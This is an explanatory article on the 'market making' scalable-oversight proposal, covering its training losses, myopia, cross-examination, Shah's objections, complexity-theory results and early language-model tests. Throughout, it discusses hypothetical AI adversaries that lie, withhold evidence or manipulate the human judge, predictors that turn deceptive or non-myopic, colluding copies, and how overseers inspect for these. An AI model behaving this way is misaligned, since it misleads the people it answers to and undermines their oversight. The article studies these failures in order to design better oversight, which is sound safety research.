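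Market making grew out of *debate*, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two AI systems argue for different answers and each learns to persuade a human judge. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker hopes people will then rely only on answers they have come to understand.

### One training run

*AI safety via market making* starts with yes-or-no questions. Let H be the human, and let the question be whether the more expensive transit design is the better one. A training run has five steps:

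1. M reads the question and predicts the probability that H will give to "yes" at the end of the run.
2. The adversary writes the argument that it expects to move M's prediction furthest, in either direction. It can put questions of its own to M first.
3. M reads the argument along with the question and makes a new prediction.
4. The second and third steps repeat until M's prediction stops changing, or until the run reaches a fixed number of rounds.
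5. H reads the question and all the arguments, then states a final probability.

Even M's first prediction is about what H will think after reading arguments that nobody has written yet, not what H thinks at the moment.

Let pₜ be M's prediction after t arguments, and p* the probability H gives at the end. M's loss for that prediction is

−p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

which is lowest when pₜ equals p*. The adversary's loss for its next argument is

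−|pₜ − pₜ₊₁|

so it does better the further the argument moves M. No prediction follows the last argument, so the developers can compare M's last prediction with p* instead, or run M one more time. Running M again is useful if they want to train the adversary by tracing the loss back through the calculation, since they can't do that through a person.

Suppose M first predicts 0.6. The adversary points out that the cheaper design would save enough to pay for more frequent buses, and M drops to 0.3. The adversary then changes sides and argues that the cheaper design would end the only evening service to the outlying districts, which takes M to 0.8. Two more arguments leave it there. H reads all four and also ends at 0.8. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

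| Arguments M has read | M's prediction | M's loss | Adversary's loss for its next argument |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.59 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.03 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 |

M's loss can't go below 0.50 here, because H is still somewhat unsure at the end. Training pushes all of M's predictions towards 0.8, including the first. A well-trained M, which is the model the developers want to use, would predict 0.8 from the question alone, because it would have learned which arguments exist and how H weighs them. The adversary would then have nothing left to gain on this question. Hubinger expects the adversary to be of little use after training, since M keeps learning its arguments and the adversary has to keep finding new ones.

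The run needs only one judgement from H, which serves as the target for all four of M's predictions. The adversary learns mostly from changes in those predictions, so it needs hardly any human feedback of its own.

When M can't determine where H will end up, it minimizes its expected loss by predicting the average of the possibilities. For example, if H is equally likely to finish at 0.9 or 0.1, M should predict 0.5. It should also predict 0.5 if H is certain to finish undecided, so someone who sees only the number can't tell these cases apart.

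Developers also have to decide when a prediction has settled. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) stopped each run when the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten predictions. By that rule, the run in the table would need one more prediction of about 0.8 to settle.

### Why it resembles a market

In a hypothetical prediction market, a "yes" share costs $0.40 and pays $1 if some event happens, while a "no" share costs $0.60 and pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader has $100 to spend, too little to affect the price, but she can change how likely the event is.

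If she can raise the probability to 0.7, she should buy yes shares. Her $100 buys 250 of them, which will pay $175 on average, a return of 75%. If she can lower the probability to 0.1, she should buy no shares. She gets about 167 of these, which will pay $150 on average, a return of 50%. In general, if the price is p and she moves the probability to q, her expected return is

q/p − 1 if q is above p, or

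(1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1 if q is below p.

Either way, she earns more the further she moves the probability from the price. The adversary's loss gives it almost the same incentive, except that the market pays more for the move up to 0.7 than for the move down to 0.1, whereas the adversary's loss would be −0.3 for both.

Suppose the price is stable even though traders can influence the event. Hubinger argues that the price is then roughly the event's probability after all the actions that would change it, including those nobody has taken yet. If the price were 0.4 and traders expected someone to raise the probability to 0.7, they would buy yes shares and push the price up.

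In market making, the event being predicted is H's final belief, and the actions that can change it are arguments. M predicts that belief, much as a market maker sets a price, and the adversary presents arguments to move the prediction. Once the prediction settles, it should therefore match what H would believe after hearing every argument, even though H has read only a few.

A real run stops after a limited number of rounds. But if the developers always wait for M's prediction to settle, no single further argument should change it much, because the adversary would already have used that argument. Two arguments that only work together could still change it, though the adversary can get around this by putting both into one message.

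### Paying for changes of mind

Hubinger found that his scheme resembled an older one by Katja Grace. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, she asks how to hire an expert you don't trust. You can check that each piece of evidence the expert shows you is real, but you can't tell what they have left out, so they can probably make a case for either side by choosing what to show you.

Grace's solution is to pay the expert every time you change your mind within a fixed period. If you hold the wrong view when the period is about to end, the expert could earn one more payment by showing you the rest of the evidence. An expert who wants the most money will therefore leave you with the right conclusion, even if you haven't seen all the evidence. You don't have to be a perfect reasoner, as long as there is some chance that the full evidence would change your mind.

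The expert needs to know that you'll admit it if you change your mind. Otherwise you could listen to everything, claim you weren't persuaded and keep your money. Grace suggests committing to act on your stated view if the period ends without further evidence, or to bet on it if the question doesn't bear on any action. The scheme seems to her to work even for questions about what you ought to do, and the expert doesn't have to share or understand your values.

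Market making replaces the payments with the adversary's loss. It also rewards the adversary according to the size of the change in M's prediction, so the adversary can gain by moving it from 0.6 to 0.8 even though H would favour the more expensive design either way.

Later arguments matter because they can correct the effect of the first. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a persuasive claim raises the estimated probability of an event from 10% to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. A seller paid only for the immediate change will leave out the context, because the claim moves the estimate by 30 percentage points alone and by only 10 with the context. In market making, the adversary can supply the context in the next round and move M's prediction from 40% to 20%. Once M has learned to expect this,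 it will predict about 20% when given only the claim.

### Why neither model should plan ahead

Grace's scheme has a weakness that Christiano considered fatal. An expert who plans ahead can make more money by splitting the information into very small pieces. The same could happen in market making.

For example, suppose M is at 0.5, and a large passenger survey would settle the question and take M to either 0 or 1. If the adversary releases the whole survey at once, M moves by 0.5. The adversary could instead release a few responses at a time. An accurate M already accounts for any change that could be predicted, so each new batch moves it up or down unpredictably. If each batch moves M by 0.1, it will take 25 batches on average to reach 0 or 1, and the total movement will average 2.5. If each batch moves M by 0.01, it will take 2,500 batches on average, and the total will average 25. Making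 each movement ten times smaller therefore gives the adversary ten times as much reward on average, and H has a hundred times as many batches to read.

An adversary with per-step myopia optimizes only for the next change in M's prediction. Moving M by 0.5 now scores higher than moving it by 0.1, so the adversary should release everything that pushes in its chosen direction at once. If there is also evidence on the other side, the adversary can gain by releasing it in the next round.

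Hubinger considers the need for myopia more of an advantage than a flaw. He thinks almost any scheme will need some form of it, and he expects the per-step kind to be the easiest to enforce.

M needs to be myopic too, because its predictions can influence what H ends up believing. The adversary might quote M's answers in its arguments, or H might consult M while deciding. Suppose H trusts M so much that a confident prediction makes H confident as well. If H settles on a probability of 0.8, M's loss can't be lower than 0.50, but if M moves H to 0.99, its loss can fall to about 0.06. Moving H to 0.01 would lower the loss just as much, so M could benefit from making H more certain of either answer, whichever was right.

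Hubinger wants M to be a *counterfactual oracle*, which predicts what would happen if its answer had no effect. The alternative, which he calls a "Predict-O-Matic", takes the effects of its own predictions into account. Both kinds can predict accurately, so the developers can't tell from M's accuracy which kind it is. They would have to check for myopia directly, using the methods already described for amplification.

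### Answers in words

A model that only outputs probabilities isn't very useful, especially if it is sometimes wrong and can't produce explanations. Hubinger's extension has M predict the text of H's final answer. M assigns a probability to every answer H might write. Language models can do this because they already assign probabilities to text one word at a time.

Suppose M assigns a 70% probability to H recommending the cheaper design, 25% to the more expensive one, and 5% to a combination of the two. The adversary then describes a cheap way of combining them, and M changes these probabilities to 10%, 30% and 60%. If H recommends the combination, M's loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, for the first prediction and −log 0.6, or about 0.5, for the second. The adversary does well because M's old probabilities were a poor prediction of its new ones.

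This allows answers that a yes-or-no question would exclude, but it may also reward unimportant changes. An argument that leads H to write "the tram plan" instead of "the more expensive design" could change the probabilities a lot without changing H's recommendation. The developers would need a measure that treats different wordings of the same answer as equivalent.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also generalise market making to decisions. Copies of an AI take turns adding information, and after each turn the developers note what the human would decide. The process ends when the next copy expects to lose by adding anything. The human then uses all the information to estimate how much each addition improved or worsened the decision. Each copy receives that value minus the cost of its information.

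This rule penalises a copy for an argument that moves the human further from their final judgement. In the run that went from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.8, Hubinger's loss rewards the adversary for both changes. If we treat M's predictions as the human's successive beliefs and score them with M's loss, the new rule gives the first argument about −0.44 and the second about +0.53.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that in equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy would gain by adding to, so the others add nothing. This isn't always the best information, and the rule works less well when the truth takes a lot of effort to defend. Suppose a true argument would improve a decision by 1 unit, but a misleading reply that takes little effort would reverse the improvement. If answering the reply takes effort equivalent to 100 units, no copy will do it. The first copy can predict this,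 so it never makes the true argument.

### Questioning saved copies and inspecting both models

The adversary gains from any argument that moves M, including a false one. Hubinger borrows a defence from a variant of debate in which each debater can question earlier versions of its opponent and inspect them with transparency tools. In market making, each argument comes with a copy of the adversary saved when it wrote that argument.

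Suppose the adversary claims that the city's own passenger counts favour the cheaper design, although it knows the figures come from another city. M doesn't detect the lie, and its prediction drops from 0.6 to 0.3. In the next round, the adversary questions the saved copy and gets two inconsistent accounts of where the figures came from, or finds the real source by inspecting the copy's internals. It shows M what it found, and M's prediction returns to about 0.6. The adversary has gained 0.3 from the lie and about 0.3 more from exposing it.

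Once M has learned that H always ends up rejecting such lies, its prediction stops shifting in response to them, so the adversary gets no reward for lying. This deters even a myopic adversary, which doesn't take later exposure into account. The method depends on the adversary finding the lie and convincing H that it is false. Hubinger hopes that this will cover all lies, but the adversary would still be rewarded for any that go undetected.

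Cross-examination can't stop M from becoming deceptive, which is a serious gap because M is the model people will use. Hubinger therefore adds an oversight term to M's loss, as in relaxed adversarial training. Amp(M), the human helped by M, inspects M for signs that it isn't myopic, and M's loss rises if the inspection goes badly. The adversary's loss gets a similar term based on an inspection by Amp(M).

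M might be quite good at helping H inspect the adversary. If H asks whether some part of the adversary is planning several arguments ahead, M predicts what H would conclude after hearing the case on both sides. The inspections should improve as M's predictions do. But M will only be good at such questions if the developers include many of them in its training. M is also still helping to inspect itself, so market making has the recursion problem too.

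### Is settled judgement the right target?

At the optimum, M predicts what people would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. Hubinger thinks this is at least as outer aligned as debate. Two debaters find the best arguments for the two most convincing answers, whereas a market-making adversary can argue for any answer. If one debater defends the cheaper transit design and the other defends the more expensive one, neither has a reason to argue that the city should build nothing. The adversary would make that argument if it expected the argument to change M's prediction. Hubinger doesn't hold this view very strongly, though, and the argument only gives market making an advantage on questions with more than two serious answers.

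Both schemes fail if H finds a false argument more convincing than any true one. H might still believe the passenger forecast based on the wrong city's figures after hearing every objection, because H finds the objections too technical. M would then correctly predict that H will believe the forecast, and no further argument would change that prediction, even though the forecast is wrong about the transit system.

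### Two models to keep safe

Hubinger's case for inner alignment depends mainly on the kind of myopia each scheme needs. Debaters have to plan ahead, because a good opening speech anticipates the replies. An overseer can therefore only require per-episode myopia, where each debate is one episode. To check for this, the overseer has to find out how far ahead the debater plans, and planning for the last speech of one debate may look very similar to planning for the first speech of the next.

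Market making doesn't require the model to plan across steps, so the overseer only has to find out whether it does. Hubinger thinks this is considerably easier, and considers it market making's most important advantage over debate for inner alignment.

The check may be harder than it sounds. M has to predict how a long series of arguments will affect H, so it probably needs to represent future rounds internally. The adversary may also need to plan to write one long, coherent argument. The overseer would have to distinguish this legitimate foresight from foresight that M or the adversary uses to get a better result in a later step.

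Market making also requires developers to align two models, M and the adversary, while amplification and debate require them to align only one. Developers use the adversary only in training, but a misaligned adversary could still affect M, because people read its arguments and M learns from their conclusions. One advantage of having two models is that M can oversee the adversary without taking part in the argument. In ordinary debate, the debaters have to oversee each other, though Hubinger points out that developers could add a separate overseer there too.

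### Usefulness and the comparison with amplification

Hubinger thinks developers could probably train both models competitively by fine-tuning existing language models, but he is unsure how well that would work. The result should be better than the original model at predicting what a person will think after hearing the relevant arguments. M would then answer questions rather than act by itself as an agent. He thinks this is enough if people mainly want advanced AI for work such as advising chief executives or helping AI researchers. It would be much less useful for controlling a robot's hands.

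Per-step myopia doesn't distinguish market making from amplification, since an overseer can also check for it in most forms of amplification. In a footnote, Hubinger claims that market making looks more competitive than imitation and looks better than approval on outer alignment. His overview of 11 proposals has more detail on the amplification schemes.

The first half is plausible because the adversary can suggest the unusual timetable, and H only has to recognise its merits. But approval has the same advantage over imitation, so this is no reason to prefer market making to approval.

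Approval rewards M for presenting a forecast that H will rate highly, whereas market making rewards M only for correctly predicting whether H will still believe the forecast at the end. Market making also rewards the adversary for refuting the forecast. An approval overseer can ask M for objections too, but M's reward then depends on how useful its reply looks, while the adversary's depends on how far its objection moves M's prediction of H's verdict. The adversary should therefore produce better objections, provided that M predicts H's reactions accurately enough for the right objections to be rewarded.

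## Objections to market making and the tests so far

Market making trains M to predict the belief that a human, H, would hold once no further argument could change it. But a belief can become hard to shift for reasons unrelated to its truth. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, the user Ofer imagined an adversary whose first message manipulates H into giving an extreme answer and ignoring everything that follows. The message might persuade H that the cheaper transit design is a fraud and that all later messages are part of the cover-up. H then puts the probability that the more expensive design is better at 0.99 and stops reading. M's prediction settles at 0.99, and the adversary earns a large reward. Questioning a saved copy of the adversary can't fix this, because H would have to read the result. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same problem.

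Some beliefs also take far longer to settle than any training run would last. Another commenter asked what M would do with a question as hard for H as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" would have been for an educated person in 1690. People have argued about that question for centuries and still disagree. If every run stops after a fixed number of rounds, M's target for such a question is whatever H thinks at that point, which may depend mostly on H's background and temperament.

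Hubinger would stop a run only when M's prediction had settled, but M might still be given questions that take longer to settle than any in its training. He said he couldn't really say what would happen then. He guessed that simply scaling up current methods would produce a deceptive model, and that a model that wasn't deceptive would probably pursue some odd substitute for H's settled view. The commenter was thinking of urgent decisions, such as whether to support a proposed system of government based on AI. Hubinger hoped that people could put off such irreversible decisions, but granted that this might not be realistic.

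### Shah's comparison with debate

Rohin Shah liked the simplicity of market making but thought it would be less competitive than debate. His argument uses three classes of problem from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
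- NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A very large sudoku may take ages to solve, but checking a completed grid is quick.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A full proof has to cover every reply to every move, so it is usually far too long to read.

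If H can solve the problems in P, market making corresponds to NP and debate corresponds to PSPACE. In market making, H has to work out the right answer from the arguments in the transcript, so the adversary can help only if a short proof exists. In debate, H only has to decide which of two arguments is better. Each debater can attack the weakest claim the other makes, so H reads a single path through a huge tree of claims, and a debater who relies on a false claim anywhere in the tree risks losing.

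Shah's example is adding up a list of numbers when H can add only two at a time and each argument can cover only one such addition. Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one debater states the total and the sum of each half of the list. If the total is wrong but the two sums add up to it, at least one of those sums must be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. They split it again, and after ten splits in all they reach a single number that H can check. In market making, H has no reason to believe the adversary's claim about half the list, so the adversary has to build up the total through 1,023 separate additions. Market making with transcripts as short as debate's would therefore answer fewer questions, and longer transcripts would make training take more computation.

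### Letting arguments cite M

Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote M's own answers to smaller cases, and changed the procedure so that it could put any question to M. In the adding example, H then accepts only two kinds of argument:

1. The sum of a list with one number is that number.
2. The sum of a longer list is z, because M's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

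One example is the list 3, 9, 4, 6. If M gives the wrong sum for the list that contains only 3, the adversary can use the first kind of argument to move M's prediction. An M that the adversary can't exploit must therefore be right about every one-number list. The only argument H will accept about the list 3, 9 then gives 12, so M must be right about that list too. Similarly, M must give 10 for 4, 6, and then 22 for the whole list. By induction, such an M is right about lists of any length, and H never has to read more than one argument.

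Hubinger then extended this to every problem in R, the class of *decidable* problems, which some program always answers correctly in a finite time. H accepts an argument if it contains the program's correct next step and M's prediction of what the program will answer from there. Each question is one step closer to the end of the program's run than the one before, so the same induction works. The best earlier result for debate was NEXP, a smaller class of problems whose proofs can be exponentially long.

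One commenter objected that a useful result has to allow for mistakes by M. If each of the 1,023 additions has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all correct is about 1 in 29,000. M's figures for the two halves may then disagree with the correct total, and training won't necessarily reward the correct total. Hubinger answered that his proof was about the limit of infinite training data.

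### Arguments that go round in a circle

Shah's main objection was that H now has to trust M's answers to questions that H can't check. Early in training many of these answers are wrong, and the adversary can quote them. The adding example still works because every claim depends on claims about shorter lists, and H can check the shortest ones. But arguments don't always lead to smaller cases. Shah imagined that M answers 2 to "What is 8 − 5?" and 8 to "What is 2 + 5?" The adversary can defend each answer by quoting the other, and H can check that each follows from the other. If the sums were much longer, H couldn't check either answer directly, so M might settle on both wrong answers.

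Amplification has the same weakness when questions in HCH don't break down into simpler ones. If one person works out 100 + 100 by asking for 2 × 100, and the next works out 2 × 100 by asking for 100 + 100, a wrong answer at the bottom of the chain passes up to the top. Debate is less vulnerable because H sees a whole path through the tree. The opponent can point out that the path has returned to where it started, as long as the whole loop fits in the transcript.

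Circular arguments may be harder to spot in a question like the transit one. M might predict that a tram line will be busy because many people will move near it, and that they will move there because a busy line will have frequent trams. Neither question is clearly simpler. A commenter suggested that H could give more weight to arguments from simple cases, where a half-trained M is more likely to be right, but admitted that this is less natural outside computational problems.

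Hubinger thought that H could, at least in theory, make every computable question break down into smaller ones. Shah replied that H couldn't do this in practice, and compared the claim to saying that H could in theory write a reward that captures everything H wants. But he thought the problem might not matter, since there may usually be so many ways to argue for the truth that at least one breaks the circle. Both wanted to see experiments.

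### Coin flips and withheld evidence

The adversary may also do better by withholding evidence. In another of Shah's examples, the question is how many of N flipped coins landed heads. M and the adversary can see every coin, but H sees only the ones the adversary reveals, one per argument. H counts the heads among these and assumes half of the rest are heads.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 530 of them are heads, and the adversary has ten arguments, each of which reveals one random coin. H's estimate starts at 500 and moves by 0.5 each time, so it ends close to 500. M has access to the true number, but it has to predict H's estimate, so its best first prediction is 500.3. Each argument also moves M's prediction by about 0.5, which gives the adversary a steady reward. H could avoid this with a cleverer procedure, such as adding up M's answers for different groups of coins, but Shah didn't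 think we could assume that H would find such a procedure for every question.

Shah argued that withholding evidence can pay even an adversary that looks only one step ahead. The simplest case has one coin, which landed heads, and one argument. The question is whether the coin landed heads. If the adversary always reveals the coin, M learns to predict 1 from the start, its prediction never moves, and the adversary earns nothing. Suppose instead that the adversary reveals the coin with probability p and otherwise says nothing. H ends at 1 or 0.5, and M's best first prediction is the average, 0.5 + 0.5p. The adversary's expected reward is

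p × 0.5(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.5p = p(1 − p)

which is highest when p is one half. M then predicts 0.75, even though it can see that the coin is heads.

Hubinger replied that this adversary isn't myopic in his sense, because it chooses how to behave by considering how M would have learned to respond to each option. He wants an adversary that takes M as it is and chooses the argument that moves it furthest now. He compared his version to causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, and Shah's to evidential or updateless decision theory, which can also consider what the choice implies about things it doesn't cause, such as M's earlier training. The agent in the button example reasoned in this evidential or updateless way.

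Shah then asked how anyone would train the adversary Hubinger wanted. Hubinger proposed rewarding only immediate results and adding relaxed adversarial training and cross-examination, but he said it was still "pretty unknown" whether this would work. Shah thought this was where the scheme fails. He guessed that in the coin example, M wouldn't learn to report the truth even with unlimited data and capacity, whereas he expected one could prove that imitative amplification would.

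### Why training may never settle

The one-coin case is a problem even for Hubinger's kind of adversary. Suppose M predicts 1 because the adversary has always revealed the coin. The adversary can now move M's prediction to 0.5 by revealing nothing, because H will end up undecided. Once M has adapted to this and predicts 0.5, the adversary can move the prediction back to 1 by revealing the coin. This cycle could continue indefinitely. It is stable only if the adversary reveals the coin half the time and M predicts 0.75.

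Shah raised the general worry that whenever M predicts H's final answer well, the adversary may gain by switching to different arguments. If the only stable point is a random mixture of strategies, M may give the true answer only some of the time. For example, the adversary in the adding task might tell H that it picked two of 100 numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and so expects a total of 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest numbers, and the true total is about 1,000. If this argument shifts H's answer even slightly, the adversary has a reason to try it.

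Hubinger answered that the adversary gains nothing in the long run from an argument that another argument would undo. The one-coin case gives this some support. With two arguments instead of one, M's first prediction at the stable point is 0.875. Each extra argument halves the remaining error, so with ten arguments M predicts more than 0.999. But as Shah pointed out, all the necessary arguments have to fit in the transcript. Ten arguments would be far too few for 1,000 coins, unless H can rely on M's answers about the remaining coins.

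### What each scheme could solve in theory

In July 2020 Hubinger worked out which classes of problems the main proposals could reach. He assumed that H can carry out any polynomial-time procedure without error, that H can consult M during training, and that the models can be as capable as necessary. A proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in it, H has some procedure that makes every model with the lowest possible loss answer correctly, even if H can't check the answer.

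A commenter soon improved one of the proofs, and Hubinger agreed that he had understated amplification. The table also includes the classes EXP, problems that a program can solve in exponential time, and NEXP, problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in exponential time. A *pointer* is a reference to a text that may be too long for H to read in full.

| Scheme | Hubinger's first result | After the improved proof |
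|---|---|---|
| Imitating H without amplification | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification with pointers | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | R | R |

In the first proof for imitation, H runs a program by hand. H reads a description of the program's memory, carries out one step, and asks M what the program will eventually output. This works only if the description is short enough to read, which limits the scheme to PSPACE. The commenter instead had H ask about one memory cell at a time, such as what cell 40 contains at step 1,000,000. The answer depends on only a few cells at earlier steps, and even an exponentially large step number is short enough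 to write down.

Approval reaches the same complexity class as imitation if H rates M's answer by how close it is to the answer this procedure gives. But this H can't be flattered or misled, so the result doesn't show whether M could game a real person's approval.

The proof for market making has a similar gap. In it, H considers only arguments in a few fixed forms, and the adversary earns no reward at the optimum. Shah's coin example is a reason to doubt that training would ever reach that optimum. The results with pointers also require that H can trust texts of unlimited length, which no real computer could store.

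The improved proof removes what looked like an advantage for market making, since market making now reaches the same class as both forms of amplification. The results are also only lower bounds, so they can't show that debate is weaker. One commenter argued that since we can't build machines that solve problems outside P, safety arguments about these ideal models don't apply to any machine we could build. Shah reads the classes as an analogy for problems that H can't solve alone, and thinks machines could solve many of those. He values such proofs as a check on whether a scheme works under ideal conditions. Hubinger also regards them as something like analogies.

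### Tests with language models

Experiments on market making are still rudimentary. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version with openly available language models and found that they could play the two roles. But Holmes hadn't yet implemented the reinforcement learning, so the models didn't learn from the exchange. Holmes also didn't evaluate how well the scheme works.

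In November 2025, Gho and colleagues reported a larger test in which the same language model played both the market maker and the adversary, which they call the trader. The market maker might judge, for example, whether it is wrong to clean dishes with dishwashing liquid. It gives a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. The trader then writes one sentence to move that number as far as possible, and the market maker answers again. The table shows the average change in accuracy between the market maker's first and last answers, in percentage points, for each family of models.

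| Benchmark | Subject | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | Real-life ethical dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Everyday reasoning | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS Commonsense | Basic moral judgements | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS Justice | Fairness | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

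The paper gives the GPT average for Justice as −1.0, but its figures for the five models average −0.3. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark, and the changes ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't use the arguments well and large ones have less room to improve. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model fits this pattern, with gains of 11 to 18 points on every benchmark, but Llama's 70-billion-parameter model gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, which fits less well.

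Some of the improvement may come simply from having the model reconsider its answer. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but a comparison with a model that reconsiders without a trader would show more clearly whether the trader's arguments help.

The test also leaves out most of Hubinger's scheme. It has no human whose final belief the market maker must predict, and the researchers prompted the models instead of training them. A fully trained M would give the settled answer from the start, so its first and last answers would hardly differ. The gains in the table measure how much a model without this training can improve by reading arguments. That is useful to know, because market making depends on the arguments being helpful, but it doesn't show that training on them would work.

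Gho and colleagues also didn't test for deception. They told the trader not to make up information and assumed that both sides would take part in good faith. They acknowledge that the trader has an incentive to mislead and that they haven't explored how the scheme would work if it did.

### Beyond yes-or-no forecasts

The April 2026 paper by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh makes two proposals. One is a generalisation of market making that rewards copies of an AI by how much each addition improves a human's decision. The other, the *recursive inspection protocol*, is for people who buy information. A buyer sends a language model to inspect the information on offer, and the model can buy more information to help it choose.

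The inspecting model has to keep what it learns while deciding which facts to buy. Suppose the buyer is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. While inspecting these offers, the model learns that boiling removes the toxins. If it uses this only to choose between the sellers and then forgets it, the buyer will eat rice. The buyer can make the best choice, boiled legumes, if the model passes the fact on. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing what is on offer, an ideal buyer would expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that uses only information the buyer has paid for. They don't recommend it for training AI models, because it suits information that sellers already have and can retrieve easily.

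Under Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's reward rule for AI models, an overseer could no longer require per-step myopia, which Hubinger wanted. Each copy's reward depends on what the human thinks after all the later copies have spoken, so a copy has to predict their replies. The copies could also collude if they knew how many would take part, because one copy's gain needn't be another's loss. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore set no limit on the number of copies, so that a new copy might expose any collusion.

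They have built a working server for the inspection protocol, but the paper contains only theorems and examples, with no experiment on deception. Their model also assumes that the human draws the correct conclusion from everything an AI says. If an AI often lies, the human knows how often and discounts its claims accordingly. The model therefore excludes the person in Ofer's example, who believes a false message and stops reading.

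*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) may offer a suitable test. It proposes scoring an oversight scheme by how much more it rewards an agent for telling the truth than for deceiving, and supplies software for comparing schemes this way. The paper demonstrates the method only on debate. For market making, researchers could compare the rewards of an honest adversary and a lying one, both before and after training M. The liar might earn just as much at first, but its reward should fall as M learns if the scheme works.
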